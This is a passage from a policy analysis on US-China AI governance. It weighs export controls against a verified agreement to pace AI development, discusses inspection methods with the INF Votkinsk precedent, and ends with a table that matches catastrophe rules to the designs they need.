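Amodei wants both export controls and an agreement with China, but Xiang thinks one rules out the other. Events in November partly tested this disagreement. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and rented compute abroad, which Rhodium Group considers the biggest step in technology controls of Trump's second term. Xi still met Trump three days later, and by Trump's account they agreed on guardrails in principle. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions would strain relations, though.

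So new controls don't prevent talks with China, at least in the short run. But a hotline and an undefined promise of guardrails don't require China to give anything up. A conflict would appear if someone asked its government to slow its developers while the controls stayed in place, which nobody has done yet.

The scores above suggest that the purpose of the controls matters more than their severity. If the United States would lift the controls in return for verified pacing, they make refusal worse for China without changing how attractive the deal is. But if the controls would stay in place after a deal, pacing on equal terms would keep China in second place almost permanently, so China does better by refusing.

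Amodei leans toward keeping the export controls. He writes in his second essay of "holding the line on export controls" while the United States seeks coordination, and Anthropic argues in its essay on competition with China that democracies must lead in AI. A country can't bargain with controls it has already said it won't give up. On the evidence so far, Xiang is wrong that controls and cooperation are incompatible in general, but he has a good case against combining permanent controls with a strict pacing agreement.

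As a compromise, the United States could relax the controls in stages, as inspectors confirm that China is keeping to the agreed pace. China would have a prospect of catching up, and the United States would keep some protection while it trusted the agreement least. But the United States would have to accept that chips it had already sold would stay in China if the agreement collapsed.

### Checking a limit on pace

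A verified agreement with China could reduce leakage almost to zero, but inspectors would have to detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. If both countries agree to develop at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month for every month it escapes detection. If inspectors need four months to notice, it gains two months. A country with a six-month lead can tolerate that, but the equal terms China would demand would leave neither country with a lead, so they would require better inspection.

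Large training runs are fairly hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and governments can look for such sites in satellite images and electricity records. Progress from better algorithms and a company's decision to let a new model work on its successor leave no such trace, so checking for them would require people inside the company.

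There is a precedent for two governments embedding evaluators in each other's AI companies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check missiles as they left the gate. An evaluator who can judge whether a company is keeping to its pace will usually also learn some of its most valuable secrets, and neither government would readily let the other's evaluators learn them.

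Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is in its early stages. Leicht adds that the companies haven't even settled whether a paced company would limit its models' capabilities, its compute, or the share of resources it puts into new systems. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed the letter asking for tools to verify pacing. The best objection to relying on an agreement is that these tools may arrive too late. That is also a reason to build them before anyone has agreed on a limit, and to start with evaluators in American companies, where the law can require access and a mistake would not start an international dispute.

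### Which design each rule needs

| Catastrophe rule | Main route for leakage | Design it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Almost none | None, because one country can act alone | The rule may prevent little harm |
| Testing or licensing before release | Customers switch to untested foreign models | The same rule for every model sold in the country, with test methods shared abroad | Foreign open-weight models escape it |
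| Limits on openly releasing dangerous models | Attackers use another country's open models | Shared safeguards and a matching limit in China | One capable model without safeguards may be enough |
| A short wait before a new model helps build the next one | Rivals gain a little ground with each generation | Export controls, and a clause that suspends the wait if the lead becomes too small | The government misjudges the lead |
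| A lasting limit on the pace of development | Rivals overtake the regulated developers | A verified agreement on equal terms, with a conditional law ready and export controls that both sides know can end | Inspectors miss cheating, or talks take longer than the lead lasts |
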